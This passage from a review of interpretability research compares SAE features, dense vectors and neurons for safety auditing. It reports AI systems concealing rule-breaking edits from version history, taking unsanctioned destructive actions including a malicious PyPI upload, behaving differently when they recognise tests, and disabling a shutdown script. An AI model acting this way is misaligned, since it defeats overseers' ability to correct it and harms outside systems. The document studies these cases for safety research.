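| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often. Most of them led to misbehaviour in 1–5% of cases or not at all. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. These reduced talk of testing by less and never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not fully explain the effect. The control is less informative about the dense vectors, because the researchers did not standardise their lengths.

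In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's AI assistant that could delete files containing evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window. It refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a dense vector representing being tested, it deleted the files. This suggests that the model originally refused partly because it recognized the test, even though it hadn't said so. However, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have made it reason less well.

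The researchers repeated the experiment in 50 longer conversations with an automated auditor. Two vectors each increased several kinds of bad behaviour: the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the dense vector for fictional scenarios. This agreement between a bottom-up feature and a top-down direction is good corroboration. It also means the suppression result didn't depend on having an SAE, although the SAE had drawn attention to what changed in training.

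Steering pushes a model into states it might never enter by itself, so the researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. They used an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved often enough to study, and sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Recognising tests may explain some of the model's good behaviour, but most of the variation between responses has other causes.

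Sonnet 4.5's improvement seems to be partly real and partly an effect of recognising tests. With a vector suppressed, the final model still misbehaved no more than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the research sabotage prompts. The diffing also suggests that some of the improvement is real, because a feature for "mystical", often harmful AI characters had become less active.

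Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. None of the features that changed were for deception or secrecy, though the company notes that this doesn't rule deception out. It also doesn't know how recognising a test changes behaviour, and suggests that future work on circuits might find the mechanism.

### Monitoring training and cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made features part of routine monitoring during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Its 2026 system card for the model describes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. The card also reports an analysis of the internal representations behind destructive actions, including features for "transgressive action".

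The SAE used activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card. Researchers used gradient attribution to find causally important features, whose labels include "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the summary describes an automated pipeline that found features for reward hacking, deception, awareness of being tested and distress. The pipeline periodically checked samples of training transcripts for these features.

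This monitoring is top-down, because someone had to choose those four concepts before using the SAE to find detectors for them. It won't flag a problem that those concepts don't cover.

The best-known findings concern a few cases in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In one, the model edited files it had no permission to change and altered the version-control software so that the edits wouldn't appear in its history. Features for "concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active during the relevant reasoning, according to the card as quoted in the newsletter kenhuangus. Such cases made up less than 0.001% of interactions.

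In this example, the features mainly confirm what the model's actions already suggested, since there are few innocent reasons to hide edits from a project's history. Internal evidence would be more useful when the actions are ambiguous, but it is also harder to trust in those cases, because a concealment feature may be active when the model is only considering a rule against concealment. Ruling that out would require measuring how often the same features are active when a model edits files for ordinary reasons, and testing whether steering with them changes the model's behavior.

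Anthropic reports in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. Such analyses can show that the model represents the action as a violation, but calling this awareness is a stronger claim. Whether the model would have acted differently without that representation is a separate question.

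### The incident assessments of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database.

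Mythos 5 wrote throughout that it was in a simulation, and the investigators had to decide whether it believed this. In July, Anthropic said that it apparently did. By September, the company had withdrawn that claim, admitting that it had relied too much on the model's own statements.

Anthropic lists Natural Language Autoencoders and the template lens, or T-lens, as its primary internal tools for this investigation, and SAE features are not among them. (A later section covers Anthropic's change of priorities.) The T-lens averages the activations just before a given word across a large body of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. This is much closer to a difference of means than to an SAE. Because Natural Language Autoencoders can produce made-up content and the T-lens only scores single words, the researchers regard a finding as meaningful when both tools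 point to similar concepts.

Even then, the researchers trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than the internal tools, because they have more experience interpreting those answers and reasoning. Results from the internal tools "weakly suggested" that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated.

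Behavioural experiments provided most of the evidence. The researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of responses acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model was about as likely to go ahead with the upload as before. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

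Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic says that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Internal tools can only examine what a model does in situations that someone thinks to test.

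Anthropic's tests of its monitors provided a more direct argument for looking inside models. A new monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors caught it, including ones that block actions as they happen.

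## Whether sparse autoencoder features are real parts of the model

An SAE feature can reveal a hidden objective or detect a scam email, but this is a success for decomposing the model into its parts only if the feature corresponds to something the model uses. Otherwise, the SAE has only supplied a useful direction in the model's activations, and a researcher might have found an equally good one using labelled examples.

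The strongest hope for SAEs was that they would find canonical units, meaning a single, complete list of features that don't break down further. Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do not find such units, and several properties of trained SAEs support their conclusion.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds depend on its size. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their SAE with 1 million features. It split into two in the 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in the 34-million-feature SAE, each more specific than the original.

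The researcher chooses the size of the SAE, and it isn't obvious which of the three lists of features, if any, is the model's own. Splitting might still be harmless, in the way that a larger map shows more streets. Larger SAEs also add new features, as well as subdividing those that smaller ones found. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest one.

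Absorption is harder to excuse. A general feature stays off in some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken them over. The training loss encourages this. Suppose a model represents "begins with a" by a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and "begins with ab" by a direction $\mathbf{c}$, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "about", the activation contains $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. An SAE can rebuild this in two ways:

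- Two features, with directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, cost $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$ in sparsity penalty.
- One feature, with direction $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, costs $\lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda$.

A sparse autoencoder can learn a single feature that represents both the word "about" and the fact that it begins with "a". This merged feature reconstructs the model's activations as well as two separate features would, but with fewer features active, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. The general "begins with a" feature then stays off on "about", although the model still represents that the word begins with "a".

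*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes an SAE with 2,048 features in which the feature for words beginning with "a" detected every word beginning with "ah" but only 24% of those beginning with "ab". A separate feature detected 87% of the "ab" words. Using the general feature as a detector would therefore have missed most "ab" words, and its top activating examples would not have revealed the gap. A general feature for deception could miss some kinds of deception in the same way.

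### What the features leave out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct contains some useful information. In Anthropic's bioweapons experiments, a classifier trained only on this reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the features.

SAEs also miss whole concepts. Templeton and colleagues found no feature for about 40% of London boroughs. They took 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often the names appear in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common elements almost always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live features, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion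 tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features.

An SAE can retain information about a concept without having a separate feature for it. It could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. This helps with reconstruction, but it makes the features look more like a vocabulary chosen to fit the SAE's limited size than a list of the model's parts. The frequencies might also reflect the SAE's training text more than anything in the model. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two because they had trained the SAEs on text much like Claude's own training data.

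### Why readable features aren't enough

Many features make sense to people, which might seem to answer doubts about whether they are real parts of the model. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus could explain and predict the activations of 100 random features significantly better than those of 100 random neurons. The features also weren't just copies of neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

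But people also find plausible themes in arbitrary directions, so a fair test needs controls that should fail it, such as random directions or an SAE trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Different words still produce different activations in such a network, so an SAE could find readable patterns that come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. Readable features are evidence about a trained model only to the extent that they are more readable than these controls.

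### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer an account in which real features exist and most of these problems are what one should expect from SAEs that are too small or too sparse. They assume a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. There are $M$ "atomic" features with directions $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_M$, and every activation is an exact sum

$$\mathbf{x} = z_1\mathbf{a}_1 + z_2\mathbf{a}_2 + \dots + z_M\mathbf{a}_M$$

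in which at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i$ are above zero.

The first theorem shows that this description is essentially unique if the inputs include a rich enough variety of combinations of atoms and the directions are distinct enough to recover the strengths. No other list of features can describe every activation exactly while using fewer than $K$ at a time. A shorter list is possible, but for some inputs it needs at least $2K$ features at a time.

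The intuition comes from inventing words. Someone who sees a tree next to a pavement every day might coin one word for both. The word saves effort until they need to describe a tree in a field, which takes the new word plus another that means "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient if the person ever sees one without the other.

Real SAEs have far fewer features than there are atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. An SAE with $m$ features and a suitable sparsity setting recovers atom $i$ whenever

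$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The sum measures how often the atoms that don't fit in the SAE occur. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test, so larger SAEs should keep the common atoms and add to them. This fits what Templeton and colleagues found with chemical elements.

The guarantee is weak. If the prevalence of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of $m$, so making an SAE 32 times larger increases that number less than sixfold. However, SAEs trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

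### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which software can use for search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts, and counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

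| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Many features of a small SAE reappear in every larger one | 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) of directions in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in all five larger SAEs |
| SAEs trained on different texts share features | 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% and typically 1% for principal component analysis |
| Large enough SAEs recover both general and specific features | For letter prefixes, places and species, detection was best at every level in one of the two largest SAEs |

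The third and most surprising prediction is that general features lost to splitting or absorption should eventually return. This happened with the feature for "a". The table shows what share of the words with each prefix this feature detected.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

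Peng and colleagues explain the dip with "molecules", learned directions that mix several atoms. For example, a family might have three atoms, one each for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with room for only one feature learns a blend that is active on all pets. With room for two, it learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, and no feature covers pets in general. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately.

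Molecules would also explain why some SAE features, like neurons, are polysemantic. One feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE activated on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers toy franchise. The largest SAE had separate features for these.

The dip may be due mainly to the number of features each SAE could use, rather than to its size. The smaller SAEs could use only 32 features per text, while the two largest could use 128. When the researchers raised the limit to 128 for the smaller SAEs, the dip disappeared. They suspect that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet also used too few features at a time, because the sparsity penalty was too strong, and that each feature in the cluster for places in San Francisco therefore combines several simpler features, including one they all share. If they are right, some of the evidence against SAEs applies only to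 particular settings. However, nobody knows the right setting for a real model in advance, and other researchers have found that SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn different features.

These results support the theory, which could easily have failed all three tests, but they don't yet show that features are parts of a language model. About 30% of the small SAE's directions did not persist. The researchers break molecules into atoms by treating the largest SAE's features as the atoms, which assumes that those features aren't mixtures themselves. The comparison with principal component analysis shows that not every method finds shared directions, but the shared features could still come from regularities in language that even an untrained network would preserve.

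The choice of model also limits the experiments. An embedding model's vector is its final output, so no later layer uses it. The experiments can therefore show that a description in terms of atoms is stable, but not that the model computes with those atoms. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream of language models as a natural next test.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng come closer to addressing whether the model uses the features, because they compare features with the weights that read from and write to the residual stream. They check which output tokens a feature direction promotes, and also which input tokens the encoder vector responds to.

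In Llama 3.1 8B, features that respond to a coherent group of input tokens are very common in the first layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. Almost no features in the first layers promote a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, both kinds of feature are common near the start and end of the model and rarer in the middle.

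An SAE is trained only on activations from one layer, not on these matrices. Its features nevertheless line up with the matrices, and do so differently in models with different designs, which suggests that the features reflect something about how the model is built. In Liu and Deng's experiment, switching off a feature that had passed the check changed the score of its promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features that had failed.

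Features that promote no particular token may instead affect attention. In an attention layer, each token has a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. A feature direction can change either. Liu and Deng calculate these effects for the layer after the SAE and find that they peak in the middle of the model, where token-related features are least common in Gemma.

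This is the best evidence so far that features have roles in the model's computation. But the control in the switching-off experiment was another SAE feature, so the experiment shows that the weights predict what a feature does, not that the feature is a better unit than some other direction that promotes the same tokens.

### The return to neurons

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they had decided that neurons were too hard to understand. In late 2026, several of them argued that they had been wrong about neurons.

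A neuron already has the two roles that an SAE feature has. It responds to certain activations, and when active it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and output vector $\mathbf{w}_j$, an MLP layer adds

$$\sum_j a_j\mathbf{w}_j$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it has no error term and requires no training. Neurons are parts of the model by construction, so the only question is whether people can understand them.

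In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay from October 2026, Cammarata says that individual neurons can be interpretable. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata had worked on, saw a hint of superposition in a car detector whose information passed into dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron reads the car information back out of the dog neurons. When Cammarata retrained the same vision network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

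The language-model figures are rougher. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron began training as a detector for the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Cammarata sees this as a concept growing by understandable steps, but an earlier researcher might have called the neuron polysemantic.

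Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied the experiments. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. They report three results:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had one role that mattered, judging by which neurons drive them and which ones use their output.
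- Short descriptions written by AI agents predicted whether a neuron would be active on a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.

They also tested the descriptions causally by switching a neuron off, then putting back the activations that a language model predicted from the description alone, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The test is stricter than those applied to most feature labels, because a description that is only roughly right would restore the wrong amounts in the wrong places.

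The number of neurons is still a problem, though. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 neurons in each layer for each token, which is close to the 300 or so features active in one of Anthropic's SAEs, but someone tracing a computation has to consider every layer. Goodfire's figures came from one model, while inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Goodfire's own model, the share kept rises from 8% to about 18% when it includes a group of neurons that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. The neurons may still be readable, but a complete explanation of even one token would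 be very long.

### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and clues

If neurons are good units, they should also work for the safety tasks in the earlier sections. A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme and a colleague at Anthropic tested this in two posts.

The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looks at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is involved when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool and when it is asked about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John" (the tool is John the Ripper), so it looks polysemantic only if one ignores what it contributes. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved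 it to most other layers.

In the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected neurons by their descriptions, top passages and outputs, using a Claude agent or a similarity search, with no labelled examples. The results are close to the pattern for SAE features, at a lower cost:

- **Detection:** neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
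- **Steering:** adding a neuron's output vector changed behaviour about as well as trained methods.
- **Auditing:** comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, in models with backdoors and in models with emergent misalignment, among others.

They used the same comparison on models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

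If these results hold up, they are a success for bottom-up interpretability and a setback for SAEs. The circuits programme began with neurons and turned to SAEs only because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. If neurons are interpretable after all, researchers don't need an extra network to divide the model into parts. They can go straight to tracing how the parts interact, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors. Feature splitting and absorption would not arise, because researchers don't choose the number of neurons after the model is trained, as they do with SAE features.

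Features might still be a helpful summary of what several parts of the model do together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. A single feature that represents their combined effect could be easier to work with than the whole group. If features do summarize groups of neurons, that may partly explain why so few features in Claude 3 Sonnet resembled any one neuron.

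### Useful, causal and component

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims about a feature as one.

A feature is useful if it does better than a simpler tool at a task such as detecting scams or finding a suspicious training document. SAE probes often don't. A feature is causal if changing it changes what the model does. Steering with a feature tests this, but the same test works for a dense vector, which people don't generally consider part of the model. A feature's label is a poor guide to its causal effect. In one experiment published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, researchers assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had an effect when they steered with it on a given prompt.

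A feature is a component if the model itself computes it as a unit and later parts of the model use it as one. To show this, a researcher has to trace what produces the feature and what uses it, and rule out that it blends things the model handles separately.

The merged feature for "ab" words shows how a feature could be useful and causal without being a component of the model. It is useful because it detects 87% of those words. Adding its direction would probably make a language model favour them, so it would also be causal. But if Peng and colleagues are right, it is a molecule, a blend of the model's separate directions for "a" and "ab". Steering with it would work because it contains both directions. A weakly active neuron, by contrast, is certainly a component, but switching it off along with most of the others barely changes the model's predictions.

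## Bottom-up success, top-down success or a false division: the arguments

When an auditor finds a hidden objective with an SAE, it isn't obvious which research programme deserves the credit, because a useful feature need not be one of the model's own parts. Supporters of bottom-up interpretability can point to where the feature came from, while supporters of top-down interpretability can point to how people chose and used it. A sceptic can reply that the methods don't fit this division. Writing out the premises of each argument makes it easier to see where people disagree.

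### The case for bottom-up interpretability

1. SAE training produced the features without anyone specifying which concepts to look for.

One reason to doubt that SAEs are a bottom-up success is that they decompose a model's activations, which are the results of its computation, rather than the weights that do the computing. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that SAEs are about representations, not mechanisms, and have far too much reconstruction error to count as reverse-engineering. Cammarata, who favours the bottom-up approach, makes a similar complaint, contrasting the study of a network's own neurons and circuits with hypothesising a list of features, designing ever more elaborate objectives to extract them all, and usually ignoring the original network.

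2. Some of the features represented things that nobody had thought to look for.

The conflict feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the sarcasm features in GPT-4o were surprises of this kind. Nanda and colleagues describe a cleaner case, from a project by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando. While using SAEs to study why models make things up, Obeso and Ferrando unexpectedly found features that seemed to be active on a name if and only if the model knew facts about the person or thing named. Steering with these features made models invent answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. The researchers had not searched for features related to refusing to answer, so the way they selected the features can't easily explain the effect.

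Simpler methods also produce surprising findings, though. Nanda and colleagues investigated, without examining activations, why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

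3. When researchers changed the features, behaviour changed in the way the labels predicted.

Steering a feature often had the effect its label predicted, despite exceptions such as the "coffee" feature that also affected mentions of coffins. But steering with dense vectors also has predictable effects, so this success doesn't favour the bottom-up programme in particular. A better test would be a prediction that requires knowing how features connect.

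Anthropic's researchers have reported two results of this sort, both as preliminary notes. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues study how a model's tendency to avoid harm interferes with its answers to multiple-choice questions. They locate features within an attention circuit, and steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. In the *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

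4. If a programme proposes parts and the parts behave as it predicts, the programme has succeeded.

Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Bottom-up interpretability was supposed to explain behaviour by tracing how parts interact, but Golden Gate Claude, the Rakuten detector and the winning audit all worked without any tracing. Linear probes, prompts and semantic search often matched or outperformed the features.

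A defender can reply that a list of parts is useful before anyone knows how the parts fit together. Chemists had useful lists of elements long before they could explain chemical bonds. But those lists were useful because the elements were real units, and the evidence on splitting and absorption casts doubt on whether SAE features are. The two results on circuits give the defender a stronger argument. If connections predict which features will steer, tracing them would improve steering, even though the earlier successes were achieved without it.

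### The case for top-down interpretability

1. Researchers chose features by contrasting texts or behaviour that showed a concept with examples that didn't.

This describes nearly all of the steering and classification work, but not the winning audit, in which the team had no examples of the hidden objective to contrast with anything. Even in steering, the contrast only selected a direction the SAE had already learned, whereas Zou and colleagues' procedure computes a new one.

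2. They used each feature as a direction, by adding it, subtracting it or reading its strength.

This premise is true, but Olah and colleagues already described features as directions in 2020, when they set out the circuits programme. Both sides work with directions, so the premise doesn't support one over the other.

3. They judged the result by the model's outputs, with no account of its mechanism.

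The top-down side can rely most on the premise that claims should be judged by the model's outputs, which Nanda and colleagues recommend outright. They consider it better evidence to show that a steering vector made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail than to show that a feature affects behaviour and that its top examples suggest awareness of being tested. The vector's result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the examples. But bottom-up researchers judge by outputs too. Olah and colleagues wanted to be able to predict what would happen when someone edited a circuit's weights.

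4. Complex systems are best understood through their higher-level properties, so the methods that succeed will be ones that work at that level.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) defend this premise most fully in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Hendrycks co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, so the essay is partly a case for a method he helped to create. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They argue that a language model likewise has a huge number of components with weak, nonlinear connections, so researchers should start with patterns of activity across many neurons.

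Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from compression. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, the model could probably be far smaller. Any explanation short enough to grasp must therefore leave out many unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They add that a model often keeps most of its behaviour when someone removes entire layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the components matters more than any component alone.

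They also cite the field's track record. In one study, saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove a classifier's decision, barely changed when researchers randomized the weights in some of the classifier's layers. DeepMind researchers spent months analyzing a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the components they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

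The compression argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model. It has less force against an audit, which needs to explain only one behaviour. In the auditing game, the correct explanation was short: the model added chocolate because it had learned that reward models score chocolate highly. The worry about unusual cases does apply to features, since the "begins with a" feature missed most "ab" words. But it applies at least as much to a top-down honesty direction, which compresses a complicated concept into one vector.

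The essay is also weak support for claiming SAE results for the top-down side, because Hendrycks and Hiscott list SAEs among the failures of *bottom-up* research. They cite DeepMind's finding that a linear probe beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent. If that result counts against bottom-up research, then SAEs helping an auditor find something should count in its favor. The essay doesn't discuss the auditing game, which Anthropic had published two months earlier.

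The top-down case covers how people used the features but not how they discovered them. Someone must already have a concept to compute a labelled direction for it. DeepMind's work on refusal started from a well-known behaviour, and researchers could then find a single direction for it and remove it to jailbreak a model. Obeso and Ferrando could not have written contrasting examples for whether a model recognises a name until they had thought that models might track this.

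### The case that the division is false

1. The four sorting questions give mixed answers about a single method.

The table applies the four questions from the background section to each use, taking typical examples.

| Question | Steering | Classifiers | Audits | Model diffing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the unit come from? | An SAE trained without labels: bottom-up | An SAE trained without labels: bottom-up | An SAE trained without labels: bottom-up | An SAE trained without labels: bottom-up |
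| How does the researcher choose it? | By searching for a chosen concept: top-down | By labelled examples of the concept: top-down | By reading what is active and looking for anything odd: bottom-up | By ranking features on their change between models, or on their effect on a known behaviour: mixed |
| How does the researcher validate it? | By the steered model's output: top-down | By accuracy on new texts: top-down | By documents in the training data, and sometimes by switching features off: mixed | By steering and reading the output: top-down |
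| Does the use depend on the mechanism? | No: top-down | No: top-down | No: top-down | No: top-down |

The premise holds for all four uses, but the mixture follows a pattern. The units are always bottom-up, and the uses never depend on a mechanism. The uses differ most in how the researcher chooses the feature. Steering and classification start from a concept, while an audit is supposed to end with one. Diffing falls between them, since the researcher knows which two models to compare but may not know how they will differ.

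2. A distinction that gives mixed answers about its main cases doesn't correspond to a real difference between methods.

This premise is too strong. A hybrid car has both a petrol engine and an electric motor, but which one is running still affects the fuel bill. Similarly, the division might help people decide what to fund and what results to expect.

A funder who wants better monitors should pay for better SAEs if performance depends mainly on the quality of the decomposition, and for better data if it depends mainly on the examples used to select and fit the classifier. For classifiers, data is the better investment. Kantamneni and colleagues could not distinguish the gains across two years of SAE designs from noise, whereas training data with fewer accidental patterns helped probes of every kind. For audits, the decomposition seems to matter more, because agents in earlier versions of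 the auditing game succeeded only when the SAE's training data included the documents about reward models.

A funder would have missed this by asking only whether "SAE research" as a whole was bottom-up or top-down, instead of asking separately about source and choice.

3. The field would therefore lose nothing by dropping the distinction.

Some researchers would keep the division in another form. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces. Such an explanation is about the model, refers to things that exist in it, traces causes step by step, and is falsifiable. On this definition, it doesn't matter whether a researcher started from neurons or from a concept. Golden Gate Claude wouldn't qualify, because adding a direction explains nothing by itself. The traced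 path from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento might.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts research by purpose instead. It puts the auditing game under "pragmatic interpretability", along with steering and probing, and estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work on such research full time. Sorting by purpose is useful to funders, but it groups together methods that succeed for quite different reasons.

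In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers must either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". The worry is reasonable, since a method can improve a score for reasons nobody understands. But the OpenAI team's work on emergent misalignment did some of both. The toxic persona feature gave an early warning of misalignment and also led to an explanation of why training on bad advice about cars could make a model malicious in general.

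The false-division argument is therefore a good reason not to classify a whole method as bottom-up or top-down and then count its results as successes for that approach. It doesn't show that the differences between the two approaches are imaginary.

### Would the researchers have got there without the SAE?

Another way to assign credit is to ask whether the researchers in each project would have reached the same result without the SAE, using the other tools they had. Hindsight makes this test easy to get wrong. Once researchers know that a model exploits errors in reward models, they can use many tools to find a direction for that behavior, but this doesn't show what they would have done before they knew about it.

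The SAE was mostly unnecessary for steering. Anyone could collect texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and compute a dense vector from them. Nobody published a comparison of such a vector with the SAE feature in Claude. Anthropic's few-shot vectors mostly failed on other concepts, but they came from only one or two examples of each kind. If the aim is only to make a chatbot keep mentioning the bridge, a prompt works better than either method.

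Classifiers can also usually work about as well without sparse autoencoder features. Nanda and colleagues call the Rakuten detector an interesting counterpoint, but note that its features performed worse than raw activations on English-only data. Even in Rakuten's case, the fine-tuned DeBERTa model would have provided a comparable filter.

The **auditing game** is less clear-cut. One team found the objective without an SAE, and semantic search found the same documents from the same prompt. Nanda and colleagues admire the study, but think that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" and doubt that these would work on a real hidden goal. However, semantic search couldn't have replaced the later causal test on the omelette recipe.

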